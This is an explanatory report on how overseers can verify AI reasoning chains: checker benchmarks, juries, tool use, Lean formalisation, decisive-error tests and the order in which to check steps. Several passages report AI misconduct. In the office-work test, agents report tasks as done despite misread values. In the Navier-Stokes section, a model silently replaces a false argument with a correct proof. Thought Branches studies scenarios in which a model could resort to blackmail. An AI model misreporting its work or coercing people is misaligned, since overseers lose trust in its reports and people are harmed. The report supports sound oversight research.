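When *ProcessBench* appeared, the best process reward model scored 56.5 on it, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini scored 87.9. In November 2026, GPRM reached 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion. The GPRM paper reports a lead of 5.4 points over strong earlier models, but its own table lists GenPRM at 74.3, so the lead is only 1.5 points. GPRM is a good small checker, but it still scores well below o1-mini, and the table includes no newer large reasoning model.

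*ProcessBench* is close to solved as a test of whether models can tell that a solution contains an error. Wu, Kong and colleagues call it saturated, since most reasoning models they tested did this reliably. They attribute this to its solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length and made fairly elementary mistakes. Naming the exact step is harder, but some of the remaining gap may come from disagreement over labels, given how often the experts chose different steps.

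*DeltaBench* tests checkers on 1,236 longer chains, written by the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on science, coding and general reasoning. Annotators divided each chain into sections and marked those that were wrong or served no purpose. The score combines precision, the share of flagged sections that annotators had marked, with recall, the share of marked sections that the checker flagged. GPT-4-turbo scored highest in the original tests, with 40.8. In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues reported 47.2 for GPT-5.4. On average, 43% of GPT-5.4's flags were right and it found 66% of the marked sections. These figures overstate its performance because the scoring ignores flags after the last section that annotators reviewed.

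*Hard2Verify* covers mathematics at the limit of what models could do in 2025. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions. Specialists spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake, and 42% of the steps failed this strict test.

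Checkers were much worse at naming the first error than they had been on *ProcessBench*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 58.0 to 2.5, because weak checkers accepted almost every step. GPT-5 scored 69.7, which rose to 75.7 when the researchers asked it for a verdict on every step and took the first step it rejected as its answer. An overseer with a strong model should therefore probably ask it about each step in turn, although doing so made several weaker models worse.

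| Benchmark | What the checker returns | Best original score | Best 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | The first wrong step | 87.9 (o1-mini) | 75.8 (GPRM, 14 billion parameters) |
| *DeltaBench* | All bad sections | 40.8 (GPT-4-turbo) | 48.2 (pooled flags from three copies of gpt-oss-120b) |
| *Hard2Verify* | A verdict on every step | 85.8 (GPT-5) | 85.3 (GPT-5.4) |

The three scores measure different things, so the rows can't be compared. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 scored no better than GPT-5 did a year earlier. Models have improved since then, and the newest would probably score higher. *DeltaBench* has by far the most room for improvement, and its long, wandering chains are the most like what an overseer would receive from a reasoning model.

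### Several checkers instead of one

The 48.2 on *DeltaBench* comes from pooling the flags of three copies of one model, a group that Wang, Singh and colleagues call a jury. Each juror lists the defects it finds, with step numbers. The jurors then discuss the defects under a moderator, a model that sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution.

On *Hard2Verify*, single copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 67–69 and found only about half of the wrong steps. Keeping only the steps that most copies flagged gave 67.4, keeping every step that any copy flagged gave 80.2, and discussion gave 82.3. So the copies found different errors, and pooling their findings accounts for most of the gain. Discussion cost about 6 cents per solution, compared with 40 cents for a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7.

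Pooling does little harm on a benchmark where 42% of the steps are wrong, but in a long calculation with one bad step, it also adds up the jurors' false alarms. In another experiment, a jury reviewed 1,920 solutions to competition problems, which averaged about 150 short steps. It flagged 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, but also 33% of those with right ones. Some of that 33% surely contained real flaws. Even if they were all false alarms, a rate of only a few per thousand steps would be enough to flag a third of the solutions.

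### Research mathematics

Checkers do much worse on real papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later acknowledged. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both the team's method and an ordinary judge missed about 40% of the errors. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been justified, since nobody had checked the papers for other errors.

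A second test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. The checker had to locate and explain each error. With the stronger GPT-5.5, one run of the method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. An ordinary judge found 54% of the errors, and about the same share of its objections were right. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also found that leading models miss critical errors in advanced proofs, and that the models best at writing proofs are not always the best at checking them.

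A checker that can't be trusted on every solution could certify only those it is sure about. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers that either certify a solution or decline to. On a set of hard science questions, certified solutions had right answers 31 percentage points more often than solutions in general, but the checkers certified only 35% of solutions. Much of that benefit was available without reading any steps. Across the tests, 87.6% of certified solutions had right answers, compared with 82.9% when the researchers spent the same amount of computation on repeated attempts and kept the answers that agreed most. The uncertainty range for that difference is −8 to +18 points. Pairs of checking models agreed on which solutions to certify hardly more often than chance.

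### Accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study mathematically what a checker can learn. They distinguish *soundness* mistakes, where the checker accepts a bad step and so names the error too late or not at all, from *completeness* mistakes, where it rejects a good step. The learner starts with *n* candidate checkers, one of which is always right. It sees one chain at a time and tries to name the first wrong step. An expert then reveals the true answer, and the learner discards the candidates this rules out.

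If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,000 candidates the learner makes at most about ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step can make far more. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of step, and each candidate rejects a different one and accepts the rest. The learner has to reject every kind until the expert clears it, which can mean 999 false alarms. If it may accept one bad step, it can accept everything until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right candidate.

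Other sets of candidates fall between these extremes. With a budget of *k* soundness mistakes, the total number of mistakes need never exceed the largest *m* for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{m}{i} \le n.$$

For 1,000 candidates, this gives 999 mistakes with a budget of zero, 44 with a budget of one, 18 with two and 12 with three. Requiring a perfectly sound checker can therefore lead to hundreds more mistakes than letting it accept one or two errors during training.

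A good checker can also turn a weak solver into a strong one. Suppose a solver writes a correct next step 90% of the time. Alone, it completes 100 steps without an error about once in 38,000 attempts. With a perfect checker that sends each bad step back for another try, it drafts about 111 steps on average to complete the chain. If each step is limited to five tries, the solver gets stuck in about one chain in 1,000. Several solvers can share the work, as long as at least one of them has a reasonable chance of getting any given step right.

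An imperfect checker lowers accuracy mainly by accepting bad steps. If it rejects 10% of good steps and accepts 5% of bad ones, the same solver completes a 100-step chain without an error about 54% of the time. Cutting the share of bad steps it accepts to 1% raises this to 88%. If it still accepts 5% of bad steps but rejects 30% of good ones, the success rate falls only from 54% to 45%, though the solver needs more drafts.

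These guarantees require every correct step to leave a way to finish the problem, so the expert who labels the steps has to judge progress as well as validity. They also require one of the candidate checkers to match that expert perfectly. The checker should also learn from chains that its own verdicts helped shape. Balcan and colleagues show that a checker trained only on records of a solver working with an expert can accept many more bad steps, because its own false alarms lead the solver into situations the records don't cover.

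They treat a false alarm as the less serious mistake because the solver can try again. That is true while a model is still writing, but once the chain is finished, an overseer has to look into each false alarm. At two minutes per flagged step, this can take as long as reading the whole chain.

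## Handing the arithmetic to calculators, code and proof checkers

A checker has fewer errors to find if the model writes an expression or a short program instead of doing the arithmetic in text. Other software runs it, the result goes back into the chain, and the model continues from there. Two papers from 2022, *Program-Aided Language Models* (Gao and colleagues) and *Program of Thoughts* (Chen and colleagues), made this a general method for word problems. In both, the model wrote its solution as a program and a Python interpreter computed the answer.

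Models now get much more than an interpreter. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on spreadsheet work and gave each one a command line, a file editor, Python libraries for reading workbooks, and an office program that recalculates them. Each model had up to 200 turns and an hour per request.

### The black plastic calculation as a program

Written in Python, the comparison of the BDE-209 intake with the reference dose looks like this:

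```
intake = 34700          # ng per day
reference_dose = 7000   # ng per kg of body weight per day
body_weight = 60        # kg

limit = reference_dose * body_weight
print(intake / limit)
```

Python computes 7,000 × 60 without dropping a zero, so the program prints 0.0826..., or 8.3%. Algebra software prevents other slips, such as missing the solution −3 to *x*² = 9.

Handing the arithmetic to a program can help a lot in a long chain. Suppose 80 of 100 steps are arithmetic and the other 20 are choices of formula, input and method, and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. Alone, it completes the chain without an error 37% of the time. If a program does the 80 arithmetic steps perfectly, that rises to 82%. The real gain would be smaller, since the model can make mistakes writing the program. Redoing the arithmetic won't find any of the errors that remain.

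If the model types 700 instead of 7,000 for the reference dose, the program does every operation correctly and prints 0.826, matching the published paper's 83%. This error may be harder to see than the original one because the program prints only the final ratio. The six written lines showed 7,000 × 60 next to 42,000, so a reader could spot the mismatch.

### Units and second routes

A unit check can catch some of these errors by carrying the unit of every number through the calculation. Here, dividing nanograms per day by nanograms per day should give a number without units. If the model leaves out the body weight, the result is 34,700 ÷ 7,000 = 4.96 kilograms, which can't be a share of a limit.

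The table shows how a unit check would handle six mistakes. Two of them concern the corrected intake formula, 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117. The 250,000 is in nanograms per gram and the 0.117 is a fraction with no units, so the 0.27 has to be in grams per day to give an intake in nanograms per day.

| Mistake | Result, as a share of the limit | Would a unit check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight left out | 496% | Yes |
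| Reference dose left in milligrams (0.007) | About 8,300,000% | Yes |
| 0.27 left out of the intake formula | 7% | Yes |
| 0.117 left out of the intake formula | 16% | No |
| Reference dose entered as 700 ng | 83% | No |
| Intake from food and dust left out | 8.3% | No |

A reader would probably question the second result unaided, but 7% looks reasonable, so the unit check is useful there. The check also depends on correct labels. If the model records the dose as 0.007 micrograms instead of milligrams, the units still agree and the check misses the error.

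Another check is to calculate the same quantity by a second route. Dividing the intake by the body weight first gives 34,700 ÷ 60 = 578 ng per kilogram, which is 8.3% of the reference dose of 7,000. This would have exposed the missing zero in the published paper, where the first route gave 83%. But if both routes start from a reference dose of 700, both give 83%. Catching a wrong input requires getting the number from another source. The dose can be checked against the EPA's own figure, and the far lower median that Kuang and colleagues reported would have been a warning about the intake.

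### Rows that never reach the calculation

Inputs are harder to check when they are spread over a large workbook. Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI collected 70 requests that professionals in 13 fields wrote about complete workbooks and data files. Each request has about 11 criteria on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 20 model configurations tested, passing 38.3% of its attempts. The median was 19.3%.

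Each professional started from a task on which leading models had already failed, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary spreadsheet work. The scoring is also strict. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass only about 40% of its attempts.

In one task about a rent forecast, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was asked for a table of the tenancies whose discounts were ending or whose leases someone could end early. It correctly listed six but missed three that qualified only because the tenant had a right to end the lease. Those rights were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of the three. A program could add up the rent from the six rows correctly and still produce a wrong forecast. An overseer who checked the table row by row would also miss the error, because the omitted tenancies have no rows to check.

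Tools can also hide evidence. A program that loads a worksheet as a plain table of values drops the colours, comments and drawings. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or features like these. One request was for the location of an electrical cabinet whose label appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet.

In another case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, but only one had clearance. The model wrote that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although that information was on another sheet. That is a decisive error for a company choosing what to sell, and it involves no arithmetic. However, Garre and colleagues describe only four failures in detail, and 29 of their tasks require calculations with several dependent steps, so some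 of the other failures may have been numerical.

Models do far better on more ordinary office work. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, while it passed 30.3% of its attempts on *GDP.xlsx*. Part of the gap must come from the scoring, since the office test seems to give partial credit. The models in the office test worked from screenshots, and most of the points they lost came from misread values. They usually reported the work as done anyway. With code tools instead of a browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher.

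### When the tool is wrong

A tool's result is right if the model gives it the right input, the surrounding information is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions in *Tools Fail* and tested what happens when the third is not met. They gave five models simple arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output, in which they had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell far below what they could achieve without a calculator.

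Warning the models that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker ones most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

Python's multiplication is rarely wrong, so a model is more likely to get a bad number from an out-of-date database, a search result or another model. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. Partway through a task, one tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

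The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors of their own. Only about 32 percentage points of the 58.8% can therefore be attributed to the wrong value. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than matching models without long reasoning.

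Telling the models to check each result made no difference here, although a warning did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. This may be because a model can redo a small sum but has nothing to check a share price against when it is 30% too high. An overseer also has nothing to check a wrong input against, unless the chain records where the number came from.

### Programs that run and give the wrong physics

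A program can also run without an error message while implementing the wrong formula. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 programs that simulate heat, waves or flowing fluids and made a faulty copy of each, for example by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling an operation. All the faulty copies still ran.

In one experiment, eight openly available models checked a program, its equations, a written description and a sample of its output for disagreements. They reported a disagreement 63% of the time when the program was faulty and 47% of the time when everything agreed. They had more trouble detecting faults in the program than in the equations, the description or the output. An overseer therefore learns little by asking a model like these whether code matches a formula.

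In another experiment, two Gemini models judged whether a program was physically valid, first by reading the code and then after running or modifying it. The second step raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, by 9.3 percentage points. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a high reasoning setting, was already right 93% of the time from reading alone and gained 1.9 points.

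For an overseer who needs to find the faulty line, the explanations matter more than the verdicts. When Gemini 2.5 with a high reasoning setting correctly called a program invalid, its explanation missed every real defect in 31% of cases. It often found the exposure point, the strange output caused by a flipped sign, but named the wrong part of the code as the source. Gemini 3.7 identified at least one corrupted line every time and made false claims about the code in under 5% of cases. These were textbook-style programs, and another model graded the explanations, so the newer model's record may not carry over to a large engineering simulation. A fault that makes temperatures grow without limit is also easier to notice than one that turns 8% into 83%.

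### What a proof checker guarantees

The strictest tool is a proof checker. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests every logical step. It would reject a step such as 7,000 × 60 = 42,000. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

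The overseer doesn't need to read an accepted proof to know that the theorem holds, but does need to check that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. Lean would accept a proof of the true statement that 34,700 is less than 700 × 60, but it wouldn't check whether 700 is the right figure for a safe dose of BDE-209. Lean's main mathematical library also defines division by zero as zero, so a formal version that mistakenly set the body weight to 0 could prove that the intake is 0% of the limit.

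Mathematical statements have similar gaps. According to *AIProver* (2026), a written theorem often leaves assumptions implicit, such as that a set is not empty, and a model that translates the theorem has to supply them. If the model supplies a wrong one, it gets no signal of the error.

When the statement is right, a proof checker's guarantee can cover a very long proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are the mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a complete proof in Lean in 24 days. The Lean proof has about 43.1 million lines, too many for anyone to check by reading.

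The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, traces it to a 1986 proof containing a claim that fails for one group. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton and colleagues, avoids the faulty argument by another route, which required a new theorem.

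One of the most important proofs in mathematics contained a false step for decades, although its conclusion was true. The error mattered to anyone relying on the 1986 argument, but not to someone who needed only the final list of groups. Formalizing the black plastic paper could not have exposed its misread formula, because a formal version would have to take the figure of 34,700 as an assumption.

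### Formal proofs that leave the written argument behind

A formal proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 where the original expression gives 1, and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. Lean accepted the proof the model returned, but that proof used the correct factors.

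A model translating a written argument into Lean usually revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

In research, too, a machine-checked proof can differ from the written one. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time, together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. One written lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The two versions also differ in the content and proof of an estimate involving the pressure.

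Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can become infinite can rely on it. But a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives elsewhere is relying on a statement that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem that no program can solve. This result covers all possible texts, and a particular paper may be much easier to compare with its formal version. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it reported the extra derivative in under four minutes, but checking such a report by hand takes far longer.

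Other researchers want formal proofs to follow the written argument closely enough to expose its faults. The method in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) divides a written proof into segments before translating it, so that a gap in the argument shows up where it occurs, even if the software could find another way to complete the proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes tests that include invalid steps, which a system should not silently change or repair.

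A valid proof of a claim may not reveal a wrong step in the original argument. Suppose the black plastic paper's only claim were that the intake is below the reference dose. Its published argument would be that 34,700 is less than 42,000. A model free to use any proof would show that 34,700 is less than 420,000, and Lean would accept it. The overseer would learn that the claim is true, but not that the limit in the text is ten times too low. A translation that kept to the original steps would fail at step 4.

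## Which steps the decision depends on

Whether an error changes a decision depends on the decision's threshold as well as on the step that contains the error. The missing zero changes the decision for a regulator who would act when intake of BDE-209 reaches half the reference dose, but not for someone who only needs to know whether intake is below the full reference dose.

### A test for decisive errors

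Suppose an overseer compares a result $R$ with a threshold $T$ and acts if $R$ is higher. Let $R_i$ be the result after the overseer puts the correct value into step $i$ and redoes the steps that depend on it, leaving any other errors in place. The error in step $i$ is decisive if $R$ and $R_i$ are on opposite sides of the threshold:

$$(R - T)(R_i - T) < 0.$$

Two errors of the same relative size can give different results on this test. Suppose the calculation also included the BDE-209 that a cook picks up by touching the utensils, and the author wrote 2,000 ng a day instead of 200 (both figures are invented). The 2,000 ng figure and the 42,000 ng limit are each wrong by a factor of ten.

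| Version of the calculation | Share of the reference dose | Would a regulator act at 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors left in | 87% | Yes |
| Only the touching line corrected | 83% | Yes |
| Only the limit corrected | 8.7% | No |

The overseer doesn't know the correct values in advance, but can work out how wrong each step would have to be to change the verdict. The verdict changes if the limit is at least 1.75 times too low. No correction to the touching line could change the verdict, because the intake from cooking alone is 83% of the written limit. So the overseer can check that line last, however doubtful it looks.

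Testing one step at a time can miss errors that change the decision only in combination. For a regulator who would act at 5% of the reference dose, correcting either the missing zero or the misread formula alone doesn't change the decision, but correcting both does. The overseer therefore has to repeat the test after each correction.

### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, is a harder case of this problem. They sorted the yearly records of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by public debt as a share of GDP. Average growth was 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when debt was above 90%. Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

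Herndon, Ash and Pollin (*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, 2013) could not reproduce the result from the public data, so they asked for the working spreadsheet. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This slip became famous, but they also objected to the choices to leave out the first postwar years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt, and to give every country in a debt group the same weight, regardless of how many years it had spent there.

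With none of the three problems, average growth in the high-debt group is 2.2%. The table shows what happens when they are put back.

| Problems present | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal country weights only | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Slip and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
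| All three | 0.0% |

A small copying error accounts for the remaining step to −0.1%.

Each problem on its own lowers growth by 0.3 points, but their effects differ when all three are present. In that case, fixing only the slip raises growth from 0.0% to 0.3%, restoring only the excluded years raises it to 1.4%, and changing only the weights raises it to 1.7%. Averaged over the six possible orders of correction, the slip accounts for about 0.3 points of the total 2.2-point increase, the excluded years for 0.9 and the weights for 1.0.

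The two choices together distort the average so much because of New Zealand. Its five high-debt years averaged 2.6% growth, but the exclusions left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting by country then gave that year a seventh of the total weight, the same as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4% growth.

Suppose a finance minister would cut spending if growth above the 90% line averaged less than 0.5%. Fixing the slip would not change the decision, but either of the other corrections would. For a minister who would act only if growth was negative, fixing the slip would also change the decision, because it turns −0.1% into a small positive number.

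Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the slip at once, but in their first response, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking as *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they denied that it significantly affected the paper's central message. In a longer reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they rejected the charges of selective exclusion and unconventional weighting. They pointed out that they had also published medians, which extreme years distort less, and had relied on those in public. They quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no obvious advantage in their critics' weights. Herndon and colleagues concede that there could be a case against counting every year equally, since successive years in one country are not independent evidence, but they note that Reinhart and Rogoff didn't make that case in the original paper.

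The test for a decisive error assumes that a step has a correct value. The formula's range has one, since it should have included row 49, but arithmetic can't determine how much weight 19 British years deserve. When a choice is disputed, an overseer can run the calculation under each defensible option and see whether the verdict changes.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, did this for the choice of data series for New Zealand. Two series put the country's postwar boom and bust in different years, and official figures begin only in 1955. With the missing New Zealand years restored and equal weights kept, average growth at debt above 90% is 2.0% with the first series and 1.0% with the second. Median growth falls by 0.4 percentage points between the two highest debt groups with the first series and by 1.0 with the second. Herndon and colleagues mention only the 0.4-point fall. The claim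 that Reinhart and Rogoff had stressed, that growth is about one point lower when debt is above 90%, therefore holds only with the second series.

### Tracing what the answer depends on

A spreadsheet's formulas record which cells use which others. In a chain written in prose, someone has to reconstruct those links. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that does this in several stages:

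1. It splits the chain into sentences and labels each by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.
2. It picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim.
3. For each of these, a language model lists the earlier sentences it depends on. The links form a *premise tree*.
4. A web search checks factual claims, and a logic program checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
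5. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws a red outline around every later step that depends on one.

In one trial, a mathematics student examined a 97-step chain with many flagged calculations. She selected the final answer and followed the red links back to the source of the error. In a subtraction, the model had written that it would borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced the thousands digit. Other flagged steps were not followed by long trails of red links, because the model had tried to correct those mistakes.

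A premise tree can also show evidence that the model never used. In a chain about baseball statistics, one branch contained facts about a player but ended without the comparison that the question required.

The flags are unreliable. On 13 chains that people had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because dismissing one is easier for a user than searching the whole chain for a missed error.

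Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They rated the clarity of the display that shows how errors spread at 5.44, and one complained that the crossing lines became impossible to follow. The study had no comparison group reading plain text, so the ratings don't show whether the tool saves time or improves accuracy.

An error with a path to the answer could matter, but it isn't necessarily decisive. The touching line also has such a path. The tree is most useful for ruling steps out, though it can rule them out wrongly. ReasonDiag's method for finding premises recovers about 90% of them. If it misses links independently, a path of five links stays intact only 59% of the time, and when the path is broken, a decisive step may seem disconnected.

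Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured dependence by having the model rewrite its chain from different points. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition problems that it solved 25–75% of the time, with one right and one wrong chain for each. For every sentence $S_i$, they sampled 100 rollouts that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some replacement $T_i$. They then compared the final answers:

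$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with the sentence kept and $A'$ is the answer with it replaced. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

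Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the answer than calculations or recalled facts. In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, ranked calculations highest. It missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point.

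Arithmetic still needs checking, even though most calculations score low. They score low because the model would do them again in the same way once it has a plan. A rare slip such as 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 could have a large effect, but the filter might miss it because a sentence with "42,000" is very similar to one with "420,000". The method also takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts from each sentence produce about as much text as 7,000 new attempts at the problem. Finally, the method measures what steers the model, which is a question of faithfulness, but an argument can depend on a line that the model would have written anyway.

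An easier test is to paste a correction into the chain and let the model continue, but this can understate how much depends on the step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail and found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage it had little effect. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself had produced in that context had much more effect. The model also often brought back an idea after the researchers had removed it. These experiments concerned decisions, so the effect may differ in arithmetic. An overseer can avoid the problem by redoing the later steps with a calculator.

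Another option is to ask a model directly. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), the instructions for checking a solution first have the model list suspicious claims. For each one, it must then:

1. check whether the final answer depends on the claim, and drop the claim if not
2. try to prove the claim, and drop it if the proof succeeds
3. prove a corrected version, or move on if it can't
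4. put the correction into the solution and work out the new answer.

The model reports a "fatal error" if the answer changes or the argument no longer works. This is close to the test for a decisive error, but any change in the answer counts. An overseer could instead ask whether the corrected answer crosses the threshold. The third instruction is risky because a model that suspects a misread formula but can't supply the right one wouldn't report it.

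Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 14% of the correct solutions to one set of competition problems and accepted 17% of the incorrect ones when it checked each solution 20 times. Zhao and colleagues did not separately test how much the question about dependence contributed, and the model dates from 2024.

### In what order to check

Suppose exactly one step is wrong. Step $i$ is the wrong one with probability $p_i$, and checking it takes time $c_i$. Each check gives a reliable verdict on its own step and no information about the others, and the overseer stops on finding the error. In the order 1, 2, …, $n$, the expected time is

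$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_i).$$

Now consider two neighbouring checks, $a$ and $b$. Their order matters only if the error is in one of them. If $a$ goes first, the overseer wastes $c_a$ whenever the error is in $b$, an expected cost of $p_b c_a$. If $b$ goes first, the expected waste is $p_a c_b$. So $a$ should go first when $p_b c_a < p_a c_b$, which is the same as

$$\frac{p_a}{c_a} > \frac{p_b}{c_b}.$$

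The best order is to check the steps from the highest ratio to the lowest, where each step's ratio is its probability of being wrong divided by the time needed to check it. Any order that breaks this rule has a neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping them reduces the expected time. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) developed this approach for repairing machines in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*. A follow-up, *Decision Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1996), uses the example of a computer that can't print over a network, and notes that the planning time grows only in proportion to the number of components.

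With a fixed budget, the overseer may not reach every step, so the loss from a missed error matters too. If $L_i$ is the expected loss from leaving an error in step $i$, the ratio becomes $p_i L_i / c_i$. An error that can't change the decision causes no loss. If every wrong decision causes the same loss, $L_i$ is proportional to the chance that an error in step $i$ changes the decision.

The table applies both rules to four steps of the extended calculation, with invented probabilities and times.

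| Step to check | Chance the error is here | Minutes | Chance per minute | Chance such an error is decisive | Chance of a decisive error per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication for the limit | 15% | 1 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Reference dose, against the EPA's figure | 10% | 2 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Intake from touching, a guess without a source | 45% | 10 | 4.5% | 1% | 0.045% |
| Intake from cooking, against the original formula | 30% | 20 | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |

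An overseer who wants to find the error regardless of its effect should check the steps in the order shown, which takes 16 minutes on average. Checking the intake from cooking first, then the intake from touching, the reference dose and the multiplication, would take 28 minutes.

Suppose the overseer has 23 minutes. In the order shown, the overseer completes the first three checks in 13 minutes and has too little time for the fourth. This finds the error 70% of the time but catches a decisive error only 13% of the time, out of a possible 28%. Weighting by loss moves the check of intake from cooking ahead of the check of intake from touching. The overseer then finds the error 55% of the time but catches a decisive one 27.5% of the time. When checks are long and the budget is short, following the ratios can leave time unused, so comparing a few combinations is worthwhile.

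The probabilities could come from records of how often each kind of step goes wrong, or from a checker's scores if someone has compared those scores with actual error rates. They could also come from solving the problem several times and comparing the solutions. Zhao and colleagues argue that disagreement between solutions is a strong sign of where the errors are, though it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the solutions share.

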